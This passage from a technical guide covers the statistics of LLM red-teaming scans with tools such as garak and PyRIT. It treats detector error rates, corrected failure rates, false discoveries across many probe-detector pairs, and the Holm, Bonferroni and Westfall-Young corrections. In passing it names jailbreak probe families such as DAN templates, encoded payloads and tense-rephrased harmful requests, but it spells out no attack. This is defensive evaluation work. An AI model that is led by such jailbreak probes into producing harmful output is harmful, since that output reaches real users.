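More than half of the gap between the averages comes from Misleading, MalwareGen and Divergence. Without these three, the default detectors would average 81% and the Grok judge 88%. When Erez and colleagues replaced the detectors one at a time, starting with the largest gains, the first few replacements raised the average from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. The average peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements. Replacing all of the detectors added $5.25 and brought the average slightly below that peak.

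### How far to trust these accuracy figures

The 72% leaves out the three categories in which the detectors mostly agreed, so it is not the accuracy of garak as a whole. It also depends on GPT-5.2 being right. In *When Scanners Lie*, the first author checked this by labelling 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the attack successful and the author did not.

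The 200 responses covered 25 categories, with only about eight responses in each, and the disagreements were concentrated in a few categories. Four of the 10 false alarms were in Encoding, where GPT-5.2 tended to count partly decoded text as a success. In that category, the default detector matched GPT-5.2 on 71.7% of responses and the Grok judge on 73.7%, but the labels are too uncertain for such a small difference to be meaningful. Three of the four failures that GPT-5.2 missed were in Topic, where the default detector scored 51% and the Grok judge 60%. Erez and colleagues suggest that if both detectors do badly on a probe, its definition of success may be ambiguous and the probe may need to be rewritten or removed.

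The comparison may also favour the Grok judge. It and GPT-5.2 are both language models with general instructions on recognising a successful attack, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a correct verdict. This could explain a gap of a few points, but is unlikely to explain the 75-point gap in MalwareGen. In Misleading, the default detector's 2% agreement with GPT-5.2 is too low for random error, since reversing every verdict would give 98%. The two must be applying nearly opposite definitions of failure in that category, and someone has to read the responses to decide which definition suits the probe.

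Another drawback of accuracy is that it combines false alarms with misses. If 5% of responses are genuine failures, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate but misses every failure. A detector that finds every failure and wrongly flags 5.3% of harmless responses is also 95% accurate, but half of the responses it flags are harmless. We therefore can't put the 72% into Bayes' rule, and the published table does not split the errors by type.

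Erez and colleagues also add error bars to the attack success rates by adding and subtracting the judge's rate of disagreement with GPT-5.2. A judge with 73% accuracy (27% disagreement) and a hit rate of 40% would get a range from 13% to 67%. They call these ranges confidence intervals, but the ranges have no stated probability of containing the true rate and do not narrow as a scan collects more responses. They do give an upper limit on the effect of the disagreement, because if two detectors disagree on 27% of a set of responses, their hit rates on that set can differ by at most 27 percentage points.

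The difference is usually smaller because false alarms and misses partly cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended product titles existed in a catalogue. It made eight false-positive and 16 false-negative errors, which together moved the overall rate by only four percentage points.

### Correcting a hit rate

An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the textbook formula above for the true failure rate:

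true failure rate = (hit rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for results from language-model judges. For example, suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% flags 270 of 1,000 responses. The corrected failure rate is (27 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 10%.

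Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected hit rate can be wrong in either direction. For a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the hit rate is too high if the true failure rate is below 75% and too low if it is above. Most models fail much less often than that in a safety scan, so this detector would overstate their failure rates. A hit rate of 30%, for example, corrects to a true failure rate of zero.

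*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator and requires that the denominator, sensitivity minus false-positive rate (Youden's J), is not zero. When J is zero, the detector flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate, so a hit gives no evidence that a response is harmful. J is 0.7 in the example, so an error of one percentage point in the hit rate becomes an error of 1.4 points in the corrected rate. If J were 0.1, the same error would become 10 points.

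Language-model judges can be that poor. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions. Its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. That interval includes zero, so the judge may have been no better than a coin toss on Gemma's answers. In such cases, Fiedler recommends treating every estimate with more caution rather than simply switching to another formula.

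Having too few labels can also make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A failure rate cannot be negative, so the negative rates suggest that the estimated false-positive rate may be too high for these responses.

An analyst can reuse error rates from another set of labelled responses if the detector's error rates are the same in both sets, as Lee and colleagues assume. They point out that the sets need not contain the same share of failures, because the formula uses only the error rates within each class. Fiedler shows that the assumption of equal error rates can fail when the responses come from different models. In one simulation, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and applying the first model's error rates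 to both made the comparison less accurate than no correction. In a real comparison on MMLU-Pro, using shared error rates led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Anyone who compares two models should therefore measure the detector's error rates on both.

PPI++, the alternative that did best in Fiedler's simulations, starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample. Suppose people label a random sample of 200 responses from the scan and find that 6% are genuine failures. The detector flags 24% of this sample but 27% of the whole scan, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few failures. PPI++ adds a fraction of this three-point difference to the 6%, choosing the fraction to reduce the estimate's variance. With a fraction of 0.2, the estimate is 6.6%. If the detector is useless, the fraction falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the rate from the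 human labels. The labelled responses must be representative of the scan, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula also works with a labelled set in which, for example, half the responses are failures.

### Including the detector in the interval

An interval for the corrected rate has to allow for three sources of error: the limited number of responses in the scan, the limited number of harmless responses used to estimate the false-positive rate, and the limited number of genuine failures used to estimate sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

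[*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where *h* is the hit rate, *r* the corrected failure rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *s* the sensitivity. There are *n* scanned responses, *m*₀ labelled harmless responses and *m*₁ labelled failures. If the scan collected several responses per prompt, *n* should be the equivalent number of independent responses.

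In the example above, *h* is 27%, *r* is 10% and *n* is 1,000. Suppose the analyst estimated the false-positive rate from 100 harmless responses and the sensitivity from 50 failures. If we treated both error rates as exact, the 95% interval would run from 6% to 14%. Including their uncertainty widens it to between 0% and 21%. The harmless labels contribute 86% of the variance, so even scanning a million responses would leave a margin of about 10 points on either side. With 400 harmless labels, the interval would run from about 3.5% to 16.5%. Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small samples, which gives 0% to 20% for the original example.

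The two types of label contribute unequally, so Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 responses of each type as a pilot and then deciding how to divide the rest. Their rule of thumb would give nearly four harmless responses for every failure here, but it assumes a nearly perfect detector. Minimising the variance directly gives a ratio of 12 to 1.

An analyst can use the bootstrap instead of the formula, as Fiedler does. This means repeatedly resampling the scan and the labelled set separately, and calculating the corrected rate each time. For a scan, the resampling should draw whole prompts.

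With this many labels, it may be better to ignore the detector and estimate the failure rate from human labels alone. If people labelled 150 responses drawn at random from the scan and found that 10% were failures, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 15%. That is less than half the width of the corrected interval, which also used 150 labels. Lee and colleagues calculate when each method is more precise, assuming that the labelled responses are a random sample and that the detector can score an unlimited number of others. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, human labels alone are more precise for failure rates below 17%. If both are 95%, the limit is about 6%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did beat them on an easier benchmark.

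Safety scans often look for failures that are rarer than this. The correction is still useful when you can reuse one set of labels for many pairs that share a detector, since labelling 150 responses for each of 50 pairs would take 7,500 labels. But this requires the detector to have similar error rates on all those pairs.

### The error rates that scanners publish

garak and PyRIT now measure some of their own detectors. garak compares a detector's verdicts with labels from a mixture of people and language models and stores the results in a file that comes with the scanner. The example file in its documentation, dated January 2026, lists 38 evaluated detectors. The scanner ranks detectors by F1, a type of average of precision and sensitivity, and calls a score above 0.8 "Excellent". With at least 50 labelled samples, it also calculates a bootstrap interval for F1.

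F1 is a poor guide to the number of false hits because it depends on the share of failures in the labelled data. The documentation's sample entry describes a detector rated "Excellent", with a precision of 80%, a sensitivity of 90% and an F1 of 0.85. Its specificity, listed as "pass recall", is 75%, so its false-positive rate is 25%. Together, these figures imply that about half of the labelled responses are failures. If the detector scored a model that fails 5% of the time, only 16% of its hits would be genuine. A user should therefore ignore the rating and look up "hit recall" and "pass recall", the sensitivity and specificity that the correction needs.

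PyRIT's developers check its judges against human labels. Song describes how Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months writing and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and responses. PyRIT reports measures such as accuracy and F1 for judges that decide whether an attack succeeded, and the average distance from the human rating for judges that rate harm on a scale.

A judge's error rate depends on its whole configuration. PyRIT therefore calculates an identifier from settings such as the judge's model, instructions, scoring rubric and temperature, and stores the measured performance under that identifier. If Microsoft has evaluated the same configuration, the figures appear next to the scan results. If a user changes a setting that affects scoring, the old figures no longer apply, but the user can measure the new judge's performance on the same labelled examples. This prevents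 people from quoting one judge's accuracy for another. The figures do not measure the judge's performance on responses from the user's own model, which Fiedler's results suggest can be very different.

### Which responses to label, and how many

Published error rates are useful for choosing a detector, but an important finding needs labels from the scan itself. The most direct method is to label a random sample of the hits. In the example with 270 hits in 1,000 responses, suppose someone labels 100 of the hits and judges 30 to be genuine. Genuine hits then make up about 30% × 27%, or 8.1%, of all responses. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 5.5% to 11%. The whole interval is above a tolerated rate of 5%, so the finding stands. The analyst doesn't need to know the detector's sensitivity, because any failures it missed could only raise the rate.

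The number of labels depends on how precise the answer has to be:

| Hits labelled | Judged genuine | 95% interval for the genuine share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 12% to 54% |
| 50 | 15 | 18% to 45% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 40% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% |

Twenty labels are enough to identify a detector whose hits are nearly all false or nearly all genuine. One hundred are a reasonable number for a finding that could delay a release, and a second hundred would usually be better spent on another detector. A workable procedure is:

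1. Run a second detector of a different kind on the stored responses and calculate how often it disagrees with the first. Start with the pairs that matter most to the decision and have the most disagreement.
2. Write down what counts as a failure for each of these pairs before anyone reads the responses.
3. Draw 20 hits at random from each pair, with no more than one per prompt. If there are fewer than 20, label all of them.
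4. Increase the sample to 100 if the interval for the rate of genuine hits still includes the tolerated rate. Labelling all the hits is better still if there are only a few hundred.
5. Draw 100 unflagged responses for each detector and mix them with the hits. They show roughly how much the detector misses. If none is a failure, the true share among unflagged responses could still be as high as 3.6%.
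6. Hide the detector's verdicts from the people who label. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which, as the paper acknowledges, pulls labels towards it.
7. Have a second person label some of the same responses. If the two often disagree, rewrite the definition of a failure before labelling more.

The labels are valid for one detector configuration and one model. After a model update, an analyst can reuse the definitions and prompts but should draw a new sample of hits, because the new version may refuse in words the detector does not recognise.

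## Estimating how many failures in a whole scan are noise

A p-value describes one probe-detector pair, but a scanner tests hundreds of pairs and lists every one that looks bad. Some pairs will exceed the benchmark rate by chance, even if the analyst knows each detector's error rates exactly. The analyst can estimate how many will do so from the number of pairs tested, the cut-off for a finding and an assumption about how many failures are real.

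### The example scan

In a hypothetical scan of 300 pairs, each pair has 100 independent responses and a benchmark rate of 5%, which already allows for detector errors. Of these pairs, 270 have no real failure and a true hit rate of exactly 5%, and the other 30 have a real failure and a true hit rate of 15%. Unlike in a real scan, we know which pairs have failures, so we can count the mistakes.

The analyst uses the same binomial test as before and reports every pair with at least 10 hits. A pair at the benchmark rate has a 2.8% chance of reaching 10 hits, so the 270 harmless pairs produce 270 × 0.0282, or 7.6, false discoveries on average. A pair with a true hit rate of 15% reaches 10 hits 94% of the time, so the analyst also reports about 28 of the 30 real failures. The full list has roughly 36 findings, of which 21% are false.

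The general formula is

share of findings that are false ≈ (*m*₀ × α) / (*m*₀ × α + *m*₁ × power),

where *m*₀ is the number of harmless pairs, *m*₁ the number of pairs with a real failure, and α the chance that a harmless pair is reported. The formula divides one average by another, so it only approximates the false discovery rate, but the approximation is good when the list is long. The next table applies it to scans that differ only in how many of the 300 pairs have a real failure.

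| Pairs with a real failure | False discoveries | True discoveries | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 75% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 46% |
| 30 | 7.6 | 28.3 | 21% |
| 100 | 5.6 | 94.5 | 6% |

The same test with the same cut-off can therefore produce a list of failures that is nearly all true or nearly all false. The list for a well-trained model with three weaknesses is much less reliable than the list for a poorly trained model with 100 weaknesses.

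The number of findings helps indicate which row applies, though a scan does not show this directly. Even if no failure were real, the scan would produce only about 8.5 findings. Dividing 8.5 by the number of findings therefore gives a cautious estimate of the false share, which is 24% for 36 findings and 77% for 11. Eight findings is about what the scan would produce for a model with no real failures.

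All these figures assume the worst case, in which every harmless pair's true hit rate equals the benchmark rate. If the true rate were 3%, each pair would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching 10 hits, and the 270 pairs together would produce an average of 0.2 false discoveries rather than 7.6.

### Borderline findings are the least reliable

The 21% is an average over the whole list. In the example scan, the false discoveries are concentrated just above the cut-off:

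| Hits in 100 responses | Harmless pairs | Pairs with a real failure | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 77% |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 13 or more | 0.4 | 22.6 | 2% |

A finding with exactly 10 hits is more likely to be false than real here, because there are nine harmless pairs for every pair with a failure. Many readers would take its p-value of 0.028 to mean that it is probably real. If the scan had only three real failures, 97% of the findings with exactly 10 hits would be false, as would 16% of those with 13 or more.

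### Why scanner tests are correlated

So far the 300 pairs have been independent. In a real scan they are not, for several reasons.

Several detectors may score the same responses, so if a model happens to give unusually bad answers to a probe, every detector that detects the problem will record extra hits. In the calibration data that garak published in May 2025, a group of reference models had an average pass rate of 40.5% with one detector and 39.5% with another on a probe built from DAN 11.0, a well-known jailbreak. But detectors scoring the same responses don't always agree. On a second DAN probe, the same two detectors gave averages of 100% and 67%.

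Probes may also share prompts or parts of them. garak's core configuration gives its encoding probes the same default payloads, which they encode in Base64, Morse code, Braille and other schemes. Two other probes rephrase harmful requests in the past and the future tense, and the reference models' average pass rates on them were 30.6% and 30.8%. These similar averages only hint that the results are related, since different models could be failing each probe. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), a garak study of 210 combinations of model and probe, includes successive versions of the DAN template, from 6.0 to 11.0. If one version happens to exploit a model's weaknesses, similar versions probably do too, so the 210 results provide less evidence than 210 independent tests would.

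A shared refusal habit links the probes' true hit rates rather than their sampling errors, so real failures tend to come in groups. A model that has learned to refuse any request to play a character without rules may resist dozens of probes, and an update that weakens this habit may make it fail all of them. Detectors can add to this grouping. In the 2025 calibration data, the MitigationBypass detector scores at least four probes, so its tendency to miss unfamiliar refusals would add hits to all of them.

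### What correlation does to the number of false discoveries

Suppose the 270 harmless pairs in the example scan fall into 27 groups of 10, and the pairs in each group are so similar that they always give the same result. Each pair still has a 2.8% chance of reaching 10 hits, so the average number of false discoveries is still 7.6, but the number in any one scan is much less predictable.

With independent pairs, about 96% of scans contain between 3 and 13 false discoveries, and fewer than 0.1% contain none. With the 27 groups, the chance of none is 0.9718²⁷, or 46%. In another 36% of scans, exactly one group fails and produces 10 false discoveries. In the remaining 18%, two or more groups fail and produce at least 20. If the list also contains 28 real failures, false discoveries make up about 26% of it when one group fails and over 40% when two or more do.

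Real scans fall somewhere between these extremes. Ten related failures can look as if they confirm each other, even though they may all come from one unlucky set of responses. Checking whether the pairs share responses or templates helps show whether a cluster of failures is stronger evidence than a single failure.

Correlation within a pair is worse because it also raises the average number of false failures. The example scan assumes 100 independent responses per pair. Llewellyn and colleagues tried their method of grouping similar prompts on two small models and four garak probes, and found that treating every prompt as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They note that developers often build adversarial prompts step by step around a known vulnerability, which makes the prompts similar.

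A factor of five would make most of the example scan's findings false. If each pair's 100 responses came from 20 prompts, and all five responses to a prompt always had the same outcome, a harmless pair would reach 10 hits 26% of the time. The scan would then produce 71 false discoveries instead of 7.6, along with about 25 real failures, so 74% of the list would be false. An analyst should therefore correct each p-value for clustering before estimating how many findings are noise.

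### Why the worst result exaggerates

All 30 real failures in the example scan have a true hit rate of 15%, but the pair at the top of the list will usually show a higher rate. There is a 70% chance that at least one of the 30 has 22 or more hits. The top pair ranks first partly because of luck, which does not carry over to new responses, so a second scan of that pair would show 15% on average. False discoveries have more inflated hit rates. Their true rate is 5%, but they need 10 hits to be listed, so they show an average of 10.6%.

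The same effect applies to attack prompts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report in *The Great Pretender* that jailbreak prompts that researchers keep because they worked once often fail when retried.

Many reports highlight these inflated results. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, the guide to a red-teaming tool for AI agents, describes a table with the most successful attacks at the top and a matrix with a "worst" column. The tool labels a test case a breach if any attack strategy succeeded, so every extra attempt adds another chance of a false result, as with hit@5. Listing the worst results first is still sensible for deciding what to investigate, as long as nobody quotes the top figure as the model's failure rate.

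### garak's grades and Z-scores

garak gives every pair two grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one for the pass rate and one for the Z-score against the reference models. When it combines the grades of several pairs, garak takes the minimum so that an important failure does not disappear in an average. But the minimum of several noisy grades is usually too low, and it tends to fall as the group grows.

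Garak's relative grades treat the bottom 15% of Z-scores as "terrible", so a typical model will be terrible on about 45 of 300 pairs even without sampling error. In a group of 10 independent pairs, it has an 80% chance of at least one terrible result, which determines the group's relative grade. If the 10 pairs always agree, the chance is only 15%. A model that is equally typical in two groups can therefore get different grades on them because one group contains more pairs or less repetition.

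Users can replace the minimum with another statistic, such as the lower quartile or the proportion of pairs that pass. The developers advise against the mean and median, which hide a lot of information. The lower quartile is less affected by one pair that scores low by chance, but it can also hide one serious failure. For a first look at a scan, the minimum is reasonable if the user then examines the pair that produced it.

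The Z-score depends heavily on how much the reference models differ. On a probe that tries to provoke toxic replies, their average pass rate was 97.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. If a scan collects 20 independent responses, two hits give a Z-score of −2.2, which garak labels much worse than average because it is below −1. Yet a model whose true pass rate equals the average has a 10% chance of getting two or more hits.

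The opposite happens on the DAN 11.0 probe with its first detector, where the standard deviation was 46 points because some models nearly always resisted and others nearly always gave in. Even a model that fails every time gets a Z-score of −0.9, so no model can count as "much worse than average". Converting Z-scores to percentages also assumes that the reference scores follow a bell curve. garak publishes a statistical test of this assumption for each pair, and both of these pairs clearly fail it. On some other pairs, all the reference models scored the same, so the standard deviation was zero and garak substitutes an artificial minimum to make the calculation possible.

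### The overall score

Since January 2026, garak has also been able to summarise a whole scan in one number from 1.0 to 5.0. As garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes, the program first takes the lower of the two grades for each pair. It then calculates one harmonic mean for the most important probes (Tier 1) and another for the next most important (Tier 2), ignoring lower tiers. The final score is the average of the two means, with double weight on Tier 1.

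The harmonic mean gives extra weight to low values. If nine pairs are graded 5 and one is graded 1, the ordinary mean is 4.6 but the harmonic mean is 3.6. The developers chose it so that a model with uneven results would score lower than a consistent one. But sampling error also makes results uneven, so a good model will tend to score lower on a small scan than on a large one, even though its behaviour is the same.

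The score comes with a checksum, and two scores are comparable only if their checksums match, which requires the same version of garak and the same configuration. Even with matching checksums, two scans of an unchanged model can have different scores by chance, and garak's documentation gives no margin of error for the difference. The developers rejected a percentage scale because 100% would suggest that a model is fully secure. They also warn users never to rely on the score instead of the full results, and garak's *analyze* calls it "lossy and difficult to make comparable".

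### Repeating the scan

The most direct way to find out which failures are noise is to collect new responses and see which failures recur. In the example scan, the analyst needs to retest only the 36 reported pairs, which takes 3,600 responses instead of the 30,000 for a full scan.

A harmless pair that reached 10 hits by luck has a 2.8% chance of doing so again in a second set of responses. On average, 0.2 of the 7.6 false discoveries and 26.8 of the 28.3 true ones remain after this retest. The list shrinks from 36 findings to 27, and its false share falls from 21% to below 1%, but the retest also removes between one and two real failures. The second set must be judged alone, because adding it to the first would keep the lucky hits that put the harmless pair on the list.

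The number of findings that return when retested also helps to estimate how many are real, which a single scan left uncertain. If 30 failures are real, about 27 of 36 findings return. If only three are real, about three of 11 return. A low share suggests that most of the original findings were noise, but it can also mean that the test has too little power to detect the same failure twice.

Repeating a scan does not reveal every mistake. A detector that wrongly flags many harmless responses will flag them again. If the scanner reuses the same prompts, any bias in their selection will also recur, and at temperature 0 the responses will be largely the same too, so new prompts are a better test than new responses to old ones. Retesting only the reported pairs cannot find real failures that the first scan missed. A failure that does not recur may still be real but rare, which matters if one occurrence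 would cause serious harm.

### What published repeat scans found

Nobody appears to have measured what share of the findings in a standard scan with garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo is false. Erez and colleagues repeated each of their garak scans with different random seeds, so they had the data to study part of this question, but they were comparing detectors and averaged the runs. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest direct measurement. It found false discovery rates of 40% to 95% for language models that choose their own hypotheses to test, which is a different task from running a fixed list of probes.

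The evidence about single prompts is better. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict. At temperature 0, the verdict still changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model being tested.

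For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. Errors on the remaining nearly 10% of requests are a lot compared with the number of failures, because the model refused about 83% of the time overall. A list of individual prompts that "broke" the model would therefore be unreliable after one answer each. The overall failure rate would be much more stable, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The instability was concentrated in requests about copyrighted material, where 89% of the 112 requests had unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

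Repeat scans are more common when language models search code for security flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each scan five times. Of the 158 findings that matched flaws Snyk's own code analyser had identified, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared in only one. This supports using repetition to separate real findings from noise, although some of the unmatched findings could be real flaws that the analyser missed.

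*The History Is the Detector* (2026) gives a reason not to discard every finding that fails to reappear when a scan is repeated. Ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python library for images, each reported between 125 and 147 possible flaws. Together they reported 243 different ones, of which only 56 appeared in every scan. Of the findings supported by several judgments within one scan, 73% appeared in all ten, compared with 16% of those supported by a single judgment. But a typical scan found only one of five known vulnerabilities, while the ten scans together found four. Keeping only the findings present in every scan would have removed much of the noise, but also most of those vulnerabilities.

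## Bonferroni and related corrections: limiting the chance of any false alarm

Retesting the 36 findings of the example scan removes nearly all the false ones, but there is still a 19% chance that at least one false finding remains. Someone about to block a release may want a stricter limit on that chance, set before the scan starts. The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false discovery.

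### The Bonferroni correction

1. Choose the highest acceptable family-wise error rate, α, usually 5%.
2. Count the tests, *m*.
3. Report a probe-detector pair only if its p-value is α/*m* or less.

Suppose *m*₀ of the *m* pairs are harmless. Each of these has at most an α/*m* chance of a p-value of α/*m* or less. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false discovery is at most *m*₀ × α/*m*, which is no more than α.

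The second line is true whether the events are independent, overlapping or identical. Bonferroni therefore needs no assumption about how the tests are correlated.

The example scan tests 300 pairs, so the p-value limit is 0.05/300, or 0.000167. Fourteen hits in 100 responses give a p-value of 0.00046 and 15 hits give 0.00014, so the cut-off rises from 10 hits to 15. The average number of false discoveries falls from 7.6 to 0.04, and the chance of any is 3.6%. But the scan now finds about 16 of the 30 real failures, down from 28.

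Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing* that limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% does not make a reported finding 95% certain to be true. If a model had no real failures, about 4% of scans would still report one, and all of those findings would be false.

Bonferroni also requires valid p-values. If the five responses to each of 20 prompts always agreed, a harmless pair would reach 15 hits whenever at least three prompts failed, which happens 7.5% of the time. An analyst who treated the 100 responses as independent would get about 20 false discoveries despite the correction.

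### Holm's improvement

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to report more findings with the same guarantee. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its limit and reports only the pairs before it.

This works because, before the first false discovery, the analyst has removed only real failures from the list. At least *m*₀ pairs remain, so the limit cannot exceed α/*m*₀. By the earlier argument, the chance that any harmless pair has a p-value that small is at most α.

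Holm's method reports everything that Bonferroni reports and sometimes more, so it is the better default for deciding which pairs to list. The gain depends on how many failures are real. In Holm's example of 10 tests, six with real effects, his method raised the calculated probability of detecting both of the weaker effects from 44% to 57%. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) applied both methods to 16 groups of 156 tests each. Of the 1,798 results that were significant without correction, 1,347 remained significant under Bonferroni and 1,400 under Holm.

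In the example scan, Holm's method changes nothing. After 16 findings the limit is 0.05/284, which still requires 15 hits. The cut-off would fall to 14 only after the scan had reported more than 190 pairs.

### What the strict cut-off costs

The correction reduces detection of weak failures the most. A pair with a true hit rate of 10% reaches 15 hits only 7% of the time, compared with 55% for 10 hits. Small samples also make detection harder. With 20 responses, a pair needs seven hits, a rate of 35%, to be flagged.

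More responses can recover the lost power. With 200 independent responses per pair, the Bonferroni cut-off is 24 hits and the scan finds about 27 of the 30 real failures. That takes 60,000 responses instead of 30,000.

Comparing two versions of a model is harder still, because the paired test uses only the prompts whose result changed. If *n* prompts changed and all of them got worse, the one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. Twelve such prompts give 0.00024, which is too large for a scan of 300 pairs. A one-sided test therefore needs at least 13 changed prompts, even if all of them got worse, and a two-sided test needs at least 14.

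| Prompts that changed | Number that must have got worse |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | No result can pass |
| 13 | 13 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 30 | 25 |

The comparison described earlier, in which 11 of 14 changed prompts got worse, falls well short of the corrected threshold. Results on some prompts also change when the model has not been updated. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items in one run and eight in the next, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18. Random changes like these go in both directions, so even a model that has clearly got worse will rarely do worse on every changed prompt.

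### Which tests to count

Statisticians call the tests that share one correction a family. A smaller family has a looser limit for each test, which gives analysts a reason to count as few tests as they can. With 24 comparisons, for example, nine prompts that all got worse would be enough for a significant result.

The correction must cover every test that could have produced a finding, including tests the report leaves out. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours, but corrects for all 36 possible comparisons. Similarly, a scan that tests 300 pairs and reports only the worst 20 must correct for all 300.

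Sometimes there is more than one defensible way to group tests into families. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy, tried three groupings with Holm's method, and one result was significant under some groupings but not others. The paper chose a family made up of its main hypotheses, leaving out robustness checks and repeated tests. That is reasonable, but a scan's operator should fix the grouping before seeing any results.

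The limit also applies to only one scan at a time. A team that runs an independent scan every week, each with a 5% chance of a false discovery, has a 93% chance of at least one false discovery in a year.

### Why correlation makes Bonferroni too strict

The Bonferroni correction adds up each test's chance of a false discovery as if no two false discoveries ever happened in the same scan. When tests are correlated, false discoveries often happen together, so the sum overstates the chance of getting at least one.

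Suppose again that the example scan's pairs fall into groups of 10 that always give the same result. The 300 pairs then amount to 30 separate tests, of which 27 are harmless. With a cut-off of 15 hits, the chance of any false discovery is only 0.4%. Dividing 5% by 30 instead of 300 would lower the cut-off to 13 hits and raise that chance to 3.9%, still below 5%. The scan would then find about 23 real failures on average instead of 16.

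Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, describe this as correcting for the number of "effective" tests. Nobody knows that number in advance, because real pairs of tests agree only partly. The Westfall–Young method instead estimates the cut-off from the scan's data.

### Westfall-Young resampling, step by step

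A false discovery occurs when the smallest p-value among the harmless pairs falls below the cut-off. The method therefore estimates how small the smallest p-value tends to be when nothing is wrong. For a comparison of two model versions, it works like this:

1. Send both versions the same prompts, score the responses with the same detectors, and calculate a p-value for each pair.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, exchange the two versions' results for that prompt, moving all its responses and every detector's verdicts together.
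3. Recalculate all 300 p-values and write down the smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, counting the original data as one of the rounds.
5. For each pair, find the share of rounds in which the smallest p-value was at or below that pair's original p-value. Report the pair if this share is 5% or less.

A stepwise version then removes the reported pairs and repeats the procedure on the rest, as Holm's method does.

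If two detectors nearly always agree, exchanging whole prompts changes both p-values in the same way. Together the detectors offer hardly more chances of a small p-value than one alone, and the cut-off adjusts to this. Exchanging each detector's verdicts separately would destroy the correlation between them. If several probes share a prompt or a payload, they should all be exchanged together.

Resampling whole prompts is not enough without step 3. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of their code, resamples whole problems because results for the same problem in different programming languages are correlated. It then applies Holm's correction to the 78 comparisons between models. The resampling accounts for correlation within each test, but Holm's correction ignores correlation between the tests.

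The method also helps when hits are rare. A pair with only four changed prompts cannot have a p-value below 1/16, so it almost never produces the smallest p-value. Budig, Jung and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous Inference of Multiple Binary Endpoints in Biomedical Research* that such outcomes have almost no effect on the correction, whereas Bonferroni counts each one as a full test.

When a scan tests against a benchmark rate, there is no second version to exchange results with, so the analyst draws whole prompts with replacement, as in the bootstrap. The resampled data must represent a scan with no real failures, and *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* explains how to achieve this by centring the data first. In each round, the analyst measures how many standard errors each pair's resampled hit rate lies above that pair's observed rate, and records the largest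 gap. A pair becomes a finding if its observed gap above the benchmark, also in standard errors, exceeds the largest gap in 95% of the rounds.

### Where a scan can break the method

Exchanging results is valid if it leaves the joint behaviour of the unaffected pairs unchanged, which equal hit rates do not guarantee. For example, an update might leave two detectors' hit rates the same but cause them to flag different responses where they used to flag the same ones. The exchanged data would then mix two patterns of correlation, and the cut-off could be slightly wrong.

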